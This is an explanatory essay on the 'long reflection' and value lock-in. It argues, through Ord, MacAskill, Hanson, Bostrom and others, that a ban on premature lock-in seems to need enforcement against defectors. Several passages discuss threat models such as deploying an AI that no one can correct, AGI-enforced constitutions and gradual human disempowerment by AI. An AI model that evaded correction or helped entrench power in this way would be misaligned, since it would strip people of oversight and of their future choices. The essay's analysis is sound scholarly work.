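# Why forbidding premature value lock-in seems to require enforcement against defectors

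## What is a period of moral reflection, and what is value lock-in?

The long reflection is a proposed stage in which humanity, having made itself safe from catastrophe, puts off irreversible decisions while it works out what is valuable. Its two main advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in interviews from 2018 onwards and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They want to postpone very large decisions, such as whether to settle other star systems and for what purpose, or which values a civilisation should fix permanently. Fixing values permanently is usually called value lock-in, and the proposal amounts to a ban on doing so prematurely. The ban has to hold for everyone who is able to break it, so it faces an old collective action problem.

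Ord describes three successive stages. The first is existential security, in which the risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster from which civilisation could never recover, is low and stays low. The second is the period of reflection, and humanity begins the permanent projects that would realise its potential only after that period ends. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, reproduces passages of *The Precipice* in which the reflection aims for a final answer to the question of which future would be best. Ord allows that there may be no moral truth to find. In that case, the aim would be whatever answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they would not converge, the aim would be the best compromise among the remaining views, which might mean dividing up galaxies between them.

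MacAskill's version is close to Ord's. The passages of *What We Owe the Future* that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describe the long reflection as a stable and safe state of the world in which people debate the nature of the good life. MacAskill also wants free speech, a plurality of cultures and political experiments. AI systems could help by supplying arguments, or perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but he would leave the judgement to people, at least at first. He thinks it reckless to tell a capable machine to find out what is right and then do it.

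The proposed lengths differ by a factor of thousands. Ord's guess, in an endnote, is "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill writes of "many centuries" in his book. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several earlier figures. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, by Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2019), gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". In a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years. That same year, he suggested "a million years or something" to the podcast host Lucas Perry. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed "thousands or millions of years" in 2019, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*. MacAskill arrives at his figures by considering how much time humanity can spare. He compares the period to the time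 a person should spend thinking before choosing a career, and says that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, tens of thousands of years are equivalent to a few minutes.

The longer the reflection lasts, the lower the first stage must bring the yearly risk of catastrophe. If that risk were one in a thousand, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of getting through a reflection of 10,000 years. To keep the total risk over that period to 10%, the yearly risk would have to be roughly one in 95,000. MacAskill's condition that extinction risk must first drop "to basically zero" is therefore less of an exaggeration than it sounds.

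The case for waiting starts from past moral errors. Aristotle thought seriously about ethics and was ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery. Ord (2020) points out in *The Long Reflection*, a magazine excerpt from his book, that concern for animals and the environment came only very recently, after twentieth-century industry had done severe harm. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first with no errors of that size left to find. Later generations have so far been able to correct earlier ones, though people suffered terribly in the meantime, but they could not correct an error that had been locked in. According to the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, people who had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them; sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today perhaps factory farming. Errors in moral theory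 could do as much harm. A universe with enormous numbers of barely happy minds might be splendid if a population's value is its total welfare, but it might be a disaster if only welfare above some threshold counts and lives below it subtract value. A delay of some centuries is a small loss compared with an error that lasts for billions of years.

This argument assumes that more thinking tends to improve values, which the historical examples only partly support. They show that moral views changed and that most people now prefer the later ones, but not how much of the change came from deliberation. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejects the whole proposal, and in his *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in value change so far. He grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but he worries about the central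 powers that he thinks a long reflection would require. MacAskill accepts that anyone who thinks moral philosophy cannot make progress rejects one of his premises.

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that humanity needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its goal before each bold step that could settle a large part of the future, though it need not have finished its moral reflection. Ordinary life can go on throughout, as can reforms that people already have very good reason to think right. He suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, and notes the odd consequence that this principle might be the one thing worth locking in. He would soften this by requiring a delay or a large supermajority for the most drastic options, as constitutions often do. MacAskill calls the same tension the "lock-in paradox", because humanity has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough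 lock-in of values.

### Value lock-in and persistent path-dependence

In ordinary speech "lock-in" suggests a door that nobody can open again. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define it by what someone could predict. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out, and if afterwards the uncertainty is much smaller, with far fewer outcomes that have any real probability. They then apply this to values. Global value lock-in happens at a time if

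- before it, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values;
- after it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of these, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

One of their simpler examples of lock-in concerns coordination. As long as everyone lives on or near one planet, it is an open question whether humanity's descendants will ever be able to act under a common agreement. If many independent groups send out settlers in different directions, so far apart that global coordination becomes permanently impossible, that question is settled. Much else about the future remains open, since the settlers may go on changing their laws, religions and habits for ages.

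For Finnveden and his co-authors, the uncertainty in the definition is that of a hypothetical observer who has watched the course of millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. They apply the term "lock-in" to anything that persists for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is. Their main thesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make lock-in on this scale technically feasible.

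Ord had described lock-in differently in *The Precipice*, as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This leaves unclear whether lock-in includes a society that creates beings who are able to change its institutions but will never want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by defining lock-in by what will probably happen rather than what anyone is able to do. They acknowledge that their definition therefore does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but, after so much reflection, is unlikely to.

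On this definition, a successful long reflection would itself end in value lock-in, because people would start with many live views and finish with few. This might happen gradually, over hundreds of years of growing confidence, with no identifiable moment when the values became fixed. Advocates of the long reflection therefore cannot object to all lock-in. They object to lock-in that happens before people have properly considered the reasons for and against the surviving values, so much of the proposal depends on the word "premature".

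MacAskill regards this definition as the best available but still finds the term awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, he goes through the alternatives. Defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave excludes rulers who shape society in a certain way forever and could change course but never do. MacAskill counts these among the central cases. If lock-in is instead any state that persists with high probability, what qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "persists". A loose reading includes cases that are plainly not lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. He also considers a world in which either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. In either case,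 the system of government might change dramatically over time, so nothing in particular need persist, yet which country became dominant could still matter to the very distant future.

So he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, by which he means an effect that could easily have gone otherwise and that lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future. The effect should also predictably change how good one expects that future to be. Lock-in is then a large amount of predictable path-dependence. No clear threshold separates it from smaller amounts, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". This vagueness is harmless for a scholar, but anyone drafting a prohibition would have to set a threshold that the concept does not supply.

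History has been in constant flux, but it may still settle. MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always comes to rest in a single slot. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He says he is not confident that the relevant events will occur, and the figure is best read as one philosopher's judgement of the stakes.

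### Viatopia

The current form of the idea no longer specifies a long period. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill introduces the title word for a halfway stage in which a society has not reached the best kind of future, and may not yet know what it is, but is well placed to get close to it. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia would look like, and there could be others. His notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, mention Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own visions, people may leave any of them, and none can impose its vision on the rest.

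The notes also define a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where a best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society could meet that standard while its members still disagreed about nearly everything, as long as it was well placed to reach a good outcome. MacAskill's provisional list of what would put a society in that position includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

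He gives up the long duration because, if AI can do an enormous amount of intellectual work quickly, the reflection might not take very long. *For A Deep Reflection* makes the same point and calls the period the "Deep Reflection", in which a few years of AI-assisted thinking might achieve more than people could in a thousand. According to the same essay, Ord has since said he never meant the long reflection as a very precise proposal. A shorter period would make waiting much easier, but everyone would still need to wait. MacAskill's list therefore includes preserving a wide variety of possible futures and keeping things stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements.

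### Defection and restraint

Ord compares the long reflection with the Renaissance, and *Reading List Preview* remarks that most people at the time took no part in the Renaissance. A minority could likewise do the thinking in a long reflection on behalf of everyone else. But painters in Florence could work without the rest of Europe holding off from anything, whereas a period of reflection lasts only as long as every actor able to end it refrains from doing so.

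Defection here means an act by one party, during the period of reflection, that removes options the others were keeping open. Enforcement is any arrangement, from treaty sanctions to a world government, that prevents or punishes defection whether or not the defector agrees. Under voluntary restraint, a party faces no penalty for defecting but prefers not to, given what it expects others to do. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it dominate all others. Such an actor could end the reflection for everyone at any time.

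## Why would a ban on early lock-in need enforcing?

A decisive strategic advantage is only one way of being able to end a period of reflection. A much weaker actor might manage it by sending out settlers whom nobody could catch, or by building a machine that nobody could switch off. The argument that a ban on such acts needs enforcing runs as follows:

1. The reflection survives only if every actor able to end it refrains from doing so.
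2. At least one of these actors will want to move early.
3. Nobody can undo an early move that succeeds.
4. So the others have to prevent the move, because responding afterwards is too late.
5. Promises alone will not prevent it.
6. Therefore something has to enforce the ban.

Steps 4 and 6 are inferences, and the others are premises. The premise that every capable actor has to refrain is largely true by definition, since any defection leaves the others with fewer options. How many fewer is an empirical question. If a sect fixed its own values forever and left everybody else alone, the reflection would lose some participants and little else, so the premise would be false for acts of that kind.

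Whether somebody will want to lock in values early is an empirical question. A handful of patient governments might all wait for centuries, and nobody would move early if everyone capable of it had come to prefer waiting. But somebody is more likely to want to as the period lengthens and the number of capable actors grows.

Lock-in is irreversible partly by definition, because an option that people can easily restore was never really removed. Most actual moves can be reversed with some difficulty, though, and judging how much requires evidence about technology and war. The premise of irreversibility fails for any move that the others could notice and reverse in time. Hanson thinks irreversible change is far more common than the ban's advocates suppose. In the passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that ordinary changes add up to irreversible change within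 decades, so preventing it would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war.

The threat of punishment can help prevent violations, as long as somebody will still be able to carry out the threat. A government that launches a fleet of settlers can still be punished, because its own cities remain within reach of everyone it has wronged. But nobody could punish an actor that had gained a decisive strategic advantage, so the others would have to stop it beforehand.

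The premise about promises is also empirical, and it draws on the theory of why states fight. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi illustrates the difficulty with an example that builds on the work of the political scientist James Fearon. Two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them, so they consider giving it 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from then demanding more. Businesses solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can bind sovereign states in this way. Promises would be enough if all the parties preferred to keep them and could see that the others did too. The parties could also bind themselves, such as by depositing large sums that they forfeit if they break the agreement, as Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed for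 environmental treaties. But that is a form of enforcement, since a party that later changes its mind still loses the money.

Even if every premise is true, a reflection with no enforcer might still survive by luck. The argument also leaves open who the enforcer would be, and whether the reflection would justify having one.

### The weakest link

A public good is one that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount of such a good. Under the usual summation rule, the amount is the sum of all contributions. Under the best-shot rule it is the largest single contribution, and under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest.

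Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the summation rule, so a few free riders do little harm. A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to affect the climate much. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because every country has to take part. The reflection resembles polio eradication. Suppose a thousand capable actors each score 1 for refraining from early lock-in and 0 for defecting. If one defects, the sum is still 999, but the minimum, which determines the outcome for a weakest-link good, is zero.

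Hirshleifer showed that a good this fragile tends to need less policing than others, because voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under summation. Brooks retells Hirshleifer's illustration in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Anyone who skimps floods their own house along with everyone else's, so nobody can get a free ride. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

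The weakest-link structure alone therefore does not establish a need for enforcement. The reflection differs from Anarchia because a defector may expect to gain from ending it, like an islander who owns the only boat and wants the island to flood. The argument depends on this private gain as much as on a single defection being enough to end the reflection.

An effort that depends on its weakest link can also fail when everyone wants it to succeed. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that free riding should not, in theory, have threatened the eradication of smallpox. Yet some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, and raising money to help them was hard, even though the worldwide benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. A government that sincerely supported the reflection might likewise be unable to control a company or a sect within its territory.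 It would need assistance, and penalties would do little to help.

Brooks's objection to the island example also matters here. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. Either could build a dyke around their entire half, including the shared border, and then ignore what the other did. If the island's sides have length 1, each owner has a coastline of length 2 and a full perimeter of length 3, so protecting a half independently takes a dyke 50% longer than one along the coast alone. An owner willing to build the extra length no longer depends on the weakest link. A society that could easily protect itself against whatever a defector did would be in the same position.

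### Who would want to move early?

The simplest motive for defecting is self-interest. People who live through the reflection make sacrifices, and most of the benefits go to people in the distant future. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to do this for people further removed from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Much longer lives would help, since more people would see the end of the reflection, but Stocker observes that extending lives so far is the sort of decision the reflection was supposed to consider first. Other defectors are opportunists, who may have no complaint about the reflection but notice that they can take more while everyone else is waiting than they could win in open competition or in a negotiated settlement later.

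Other defectors would act on principle. A group that sees almost no chance of changing its mind has little to learn from a reflection and may regard every century of it as a century of lost value. Some people might believe that war or competition is the proper way to decide the future, and would object to the procedure even if it was heading for their preferred answer. Others might join sincerely and then leave when the debate turned against them. The temptation to leave would probably grow as the reflection progressed, because the losing side would see more clearly that it was losing.

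Even without greed or conviction, an actor that would happily wait may break the reflection out of fear that someone else will do so first. Stocker compares this with the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons in order to deny them to the Axis powers. He then argues that the fear reinforces itself. The more likely it is that somebody will break the reflection, the less anyone can expect to gain by waiting for it to finish, and the more attractive breaking it becomes. He concludes that if everybody knew that breaking the reflection was selfishly rational, everybody would know that the reflection had no chance of being completed.

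That conclusion depends on somebody already having good reason to break the reflection when the danger from others is small. If everyone would rather wait as long as the others seem likely to wait, the spiral doesn't start, although a false alarm could set it off. Stocker also infers that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from acting on these incentives, and that humanity would therefore have to make some of its largest political decisions before it could begin reflecting on them. The inference is too quick, because the motives call for different remedies. Inspections might reassure the fearful, and a guaranteed share of the eventual settlement might keep the losing side of the debate from leaving. Penalties should deter most opportunists, but they may not deter a group that is certain of its values and willing to suffer for them. Physically preventing such a group from acting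 may be the only remedy that works.

An enforcer would also create new motives for defection. Actors who expected oppressive policing might defect before it began, while those who expected lax policing might try to disarm dangerous rivals themselves.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about other dangers well before Ord and MacAskill proposed the long reflection. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. He argues that some coordination problems may be insoluble in a world with many independent agencies at the top. One is a race to colonise space, in which competing settlers would burn up resources that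 everyone might otherwise have shared.

Another of his problems is evolution in an undesirable direction. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes futures in which competition gradually eliminates every form of being that people now care about, while complex and intelligent organisation continues. He argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits are advantageous. The reasoning has the same structure as the case for enforcing the reflection, since a policy that left out even one capable competitor would let that competitor's descendants take over. For the same reason, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

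A singleton can take forms other than a government. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine that stays almost undetectable in daily life, a civilisation whose members have all come to accept the same basic values, and a moral code that enforces itself because those who follow it favour others who do. Their common feature is the ability to solve global coordination problems. The claim that only a singleton could solve all such problems is therefore close to true by definition, and it gives little guidance on which institutions a period of reflection would need.

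Bostrom notes that when a single state goes bad, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better societies elsewhere may inspire reform. He warns that none of these safeguards would operate if the singleton went bad, and that surveillance or mind-control technology might make it permanently stable. An enforcer that humanity set up to prevent premature lock-in could therefore cause it.

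### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi separates possibilities that Bostrom's term runs together and adds one that it leaves out. His subject is what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and the larger farming populations tended to win the fights over territory. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid a future of this sort without at least one of the following:

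- a world government, which could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted;
- strong multilateral coordination, through which separate states or other actors do the same together;
- a strong defensive advantage, which would let each society ignore its competitors.

He presents these as necessary conditions, in the sense that at least one of them must hold, and none of them guarantees success. They also give a lower bound on the risk:

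P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers for the three probabilities. Someone who put them at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, provided that humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover.

Competition of this kind can change the world slowly without anybody intending the result, whereas a defector from the reflection acts deliberately. The same three conditions would still help against both. Assadi remarks that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. But a much less durable arrangement would be enough for a reflection lasting decades or centuries.

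Only one of his conditions is a world state. For another, multilateral coordination, he cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along by one spot every day, and the fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves, without an outside power. But they had an advantage that people guarding a period of reflection would lack, because a day's cheating did no permanent damage.

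More powerful actors might build machines together to enforce their agreements, but they would have to trust the shared design. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to hide a flaw in software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

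The line between coordination and government is also blurred. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789), and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt.

If holding territory became much easier than taking it, a condition known as defence-dominance, a society could go on reflecting on its values whatever its neighbours did, and would not need everyone else to refrain from lock-in. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. But defence-dominance would also protect a defector, who could keep whatever it had seized before the others arrived. In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that the speed of light limits how fast anyone can spread through space,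 so the first group to pass through a region may gain lasting advantages there. Although defence-dominance would make it safer to wait at home, it would also make unclaimed territory more valuable to whoever reached it first.

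## Which actions would count as defection?

Claiming an empty star system before anyone else arrives is a fairly clear case of defection, because the others were keeping that option open and may never get it back. Most acts are harder to classify. Parents who teach their children a single religion also narrow somebody's options, and so does a company that buys every newspaper in a country. Four questions help to tell such acts apart:

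1. Reversibility: can anyone undo the act, and if so, who and at what cost?
2. Reach: does it shrink other people's options, or only the actor's own?
3. Independence: can one party do it without the others' consent?
4. Decisiveness: does it settle the outcome, or only make it more likely?

An act is a clear case of defection if one party can do it alone, it reduces other people's options, it settles the outcome, and nobody else can undo it without unacceptable losses. Leaving out any of these four conditions would lead to some acts being misclassified.

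Suppose a state closes an international canal. The closure takes an option away from everyone, needs nobody's consent and immediately settles whether ships can pass. It still isn't defection, but only because the state can reopen the canal next month. It also matters who can reverse an act. If a fleet of settlers would turn back only on its own leader's orders, the people at home are hardly better off than if it could never turn back.

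Someone who refuses an operation and goes permanently deaf has acted alone, and the result is certain and irreversible. The refusal doesn't harm the reflection, because everyone else can choose as freely as before, but it would look like defection under a test that ignored whether an act limits other people's choices.

Suppose that after centuries of debate, all the world's peoples send out settlers together under a plan they have all approved. The launch is permanent and closes off other futures for everyone, but it is also the intended outcome of the reflection. It differs from defection only in that everyone consented to it. A "party" can be one person, a company or an alliance of forty states, as long as it can act without the people who stand to lose.

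The decisiveness condition excludes cases like an engineer publishing a better rocket design. Nobody can undo the publication, it makes a premature launch a little more likely for everyone, and she needed no permission. But if it raises the yearly chance of such a launch from 1% to 1.01%, a ban that covered her paper would also cover most of engineering.

The table applies the four questions to eight acts. Several of them depend on technology that does not yet exist.

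| Act | Can others undo it? | Whose options shrink? | Can one party do it alone? | Does it settle the outcome? | Defection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes to other stars | Not once they are out of reach | Everyone's | Yes | Largely, if whoever arrives first can hold the territory | Yes |
| Deploying a powerful AI that no one can correct | No | Everyone's, if it is strong enough | Yes | Yes, wherever it has control | Yes, if it can dominate others |
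| Sending messages to extraterrestrials | No | Possibly everyone's | Yes | No, and nobody knows how far it changes the odds | Doubtful |
| Fixing one's own beliefs permanently | Perhaps not | Mainly the actor's | Yes | Only for the actor | No, unless the actor holds lasting power |
| Founding a constitution that cannot be amended | Usually, by revolution or collapse | Citizens' and their descendants' | Yes, within one state | Only within its borders | Rarely, unless machines enforce it |
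| Raising children in a strict faith | The children often do | The children's, in part | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing the values of children before birth | Perhaps not | The children's | Yes, for one family | Not for society, unless most parents do it | Not by one family |
| Setting up a world government to guard the reflection | With great difficulty | Everyone's | Only by conquest | It makes some outcomes much likelier | Only without consent |

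An unamendable constitution shows why the name of an act is a poor guide to whether it counts as defection. Ordinarily, such a constitution lasts only while judges, soldiers and voters go along with it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could remove this dependence by building an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and making every military and police robot obey the same text. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept their goals. The constitution's wording could be identical in both cases, so a rule against lock-in should target how a constitution is enforced rather than whether it forbids amendment.

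The two rows about children differ in a similar way. MacAskill observes that values have changed partly because children did not inherit their parents' values. He cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and he thinks the same may be true of moral progress. Parents who raise their children strictly often fail to pass on their values. Parents who could choose their children's convictions would succeed far more often, and if a whole society did this, it might entrench the moral norms of its time, even though each family contributed little.

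Sending messages to extraterrestrials fails the test of decisiveness, but it may still be dangerous. No one can recall a radio signal or know who might hear it. Even a tiny chance of an enormous effect on everyone could justify a ban, so an act may deserve regulation even if it is not plainly defection.

Some acts on the list may also be necessary to reach a safe period of reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. He doubts that people could later undo certain political reforms of this kind, or changes to human nature, the way they might repair environmental damage.

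### Small choices that add up

Hanson's October 2021 objection concerns changes that no individual act brings about. People make many small, local choices, which are often correlated because people influence one another's expectations and desires and because today's choices affect tomorrow's. Within a few decades, he argues, the combined change is often so broad and deep that it would be extremely hard to reverse, even if reversal remained possible in principle.

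A town can lose its railway in this way. Travellers decide one trip at a time to drive instead, the railway closes for lack of fares, and builders put houses on the old line. Most of the town might have paid to keep the trains running if anyone had asked. None of the travellers did anything that would count as defection under the four questions, since each decision to drive was easy to reverse and settled nothing.

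If irreversible change usually happens like this, a ban on it would have to govern ordinary decisions about which technologies to adopt, where to live, what to buy and perhaps how many children to have. In Hanson's view, coordination that controlled so much of people's lives for centuries would deserve to be called world government.

Hanson adds that the ban would itself change society enormously. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the regime might continue forever. He concedes that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to give people longer to consider especially important actions.

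Hanson's argument is strong against a ban on irreversible change, which is how Ord and MacAskill often describe their proposal, but weaker against a ban on value lock-in. The printing press changed Europe irreversibly, but it probably gave later Europeans more possible futures. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, lock-in requires the range of likely outcomes to shrink, and a permanent change doesn't necessarily shrink it. Hanson would have to show that ordinary change narrows the range of values people might end up with, as well as changing those values. His post doesn't try to show this, though some ordinary changes surely do narrow that range.

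Banning only actions that are impossible to reverse, even with unlimited money and cooperation, would not work either. With those, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, or of sending something away too fast to catch. Such a ban would permit a world dictatorship, because everybody could in principle rise up together.

### Could a short list be enough?

The obvious reply to Hanson is to ban only a few discrete acts. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, in the passage that MichaelA quotes, suggests something like this when it describes the reflection as a wait before "an irreversible decision of immense importance", such as whether to attempt spreading to the stars. Ord's guess about how to achieve existential security is broadly similar. He would prefer "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that stop actors in one or two countries from endangering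 everyone.

Such a list would make the enforcer's job much smaller. To prevent probe launches and the deployment of uncorrectable AI, inspectors would mostly need to watch launch sites, large factories and computing centres, and could ignore what people bought or taught their children. Hanson's concession about a few limited areas seems to allow this, at least if the period is short.

But Ord and MacAskill also want to prevent things that would not fit on the list. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord would postpone bold steps such as genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt many new biological forms. Those would come about through millions of private decisions. MacAskill goes further in the passages reproduced in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company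 from dominating a market, because cultures gain influence through immigration, birth rates and success in new environments, none of which makes their values better. He thinks that under an entirely laissez-faire approach, cultural evolution would eventually decide the future. Hanson makes a similar point about ordinary change but draws the opposite conclusion.

Drift of this sort could end a reflection even if everyone obeyed the list. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity might permanently lose its influence through AI without any plot or sudden seizure of power. Firms would replace workers and managers with AI because it was better and cheaper, and firms that refused would lose to competitors. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of by its citizens would have less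 reason to listen to them. Every step would make sense to whoever took it, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

They propose measuring the problem, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also consider limits on AI's role in the economy and government, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the greater the incentive to evade it, and if only some countries adopt it, the countries whose people have lost the most influence may have the strongest economies.

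This sequence of events is not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, and that in one of them AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. A population that had set aside decades to think about its future might well notice the loss and object. Kulveit and his co-authors, replying to a similar point, say that noticing may not be enough, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence governments and public opinion.

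Not all drift is so hard to reach with a list. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group consisting of one AI language model and N − 1 people who use it. All of them are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The people make their own observations and also consult the AI, which in turn learns from their opinions. They treat its answers as independent evidence, although these partly repeat what they told it themselves, so everyone counts the same evidence again and again. Let λ₁ be the trust that the AI places in each person's belief, and λ₂ the trust that each person places in the AI's, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. The group is then certain never to settle on the truth if

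(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. If one of them stopped using the AI, the product would fall by only 1%, so one person's decision to use it would rarely determine whether lock-in happens.

The theorem concerns an idealised group whose members never talk to one another, and Qiu and his co-authors acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in. Their evidence from real conversations with GPT models is also mixed. The diversity of ideas in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in some cases it rose over time. Still, every loop in the model passes through a single AI system, so its developer could keep the product below 1 by training the system less heavily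 on its users' opinions, and a short list could require that. No single party has that kind of control over competition between thousands of firms and governments.

A short list therefore leaves much of the drift unaddressed. That is a weakness in the proposal for a reflection, but it does little to support enforcement against defectors, because drift involves no defector to punish. Addressing drift could require taxes, subsidies or new institutions and, if Hanson is right, a power over daily life that few people would accept. A list that was adequate for a five-year reflection might be useless for one lasting five hundred years, although rapid progress in AI could fit several decades' worth of drift into those five years.

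### The cost of a vague rule

Even a short list needs a definition of lock-in, and the available definitions disagree. *What is lock-in?* collects several. According to Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Astronauts' footprints on the Moon would qualify, because they should last for millions of years. Riedel's 2021 definition requires a singleton run by AGI, with unchanging values. This excludes the footprints, but it also excludes a fleet of probes launched by one country among many.

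An enforcer with a loose definition of defection would forbid harmless acts, which could damage the reflection itself. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. MacAskill's own aims also conflict, since he wants both a wide variety of political experiments and the prevention of smaller-scale lock-ins. A new community whose members bind themselves to its charter for life might count as an experiment or a lock-in.

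A strict definition would miss decisive acts that look ordinary at the time. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps would keep them in power for more than 10,000 years, though the first might look like a routine extension of emergency powers. He also thinks the founders of the United States may have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, which would happen if the country won the race to superintelligence and the new world order had AI-enforced institutions based on liberal ideas. Nobody applying the four questions in 1787 would have called the Constitution a defection, because it allowed amendments, governed a small part of the world and settled very little beyond it.

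MacAskill admits that the concept of lock-in has no bright line, but lawmakers often manage without one. No natural boundary separates a safe driving speed from a dangerous one, so lawmakers choose a number, and it matters little that driving slightly faster is usually harmless. A threshold for lock-in would be just as arbitrary, but wrongly permitting even one act could be a permanent mistake. The drafters would therefore have to set the threshold very cautiously, and the more cautious they were, the more harmless acts they would forbid and the more of ordinary life the enforcer would have to watch.

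## Could one launch of self-replicating space probes end the deliberation?

A ban on launching self-replicating space probes seems to need no arbitrary threshold, since a launch either happens or it doesn't. Such a probe would land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, and build more machines, including copies of itself. The number of probes a defector launched would hardly matter, because one could grow into an industry that launched billions more.

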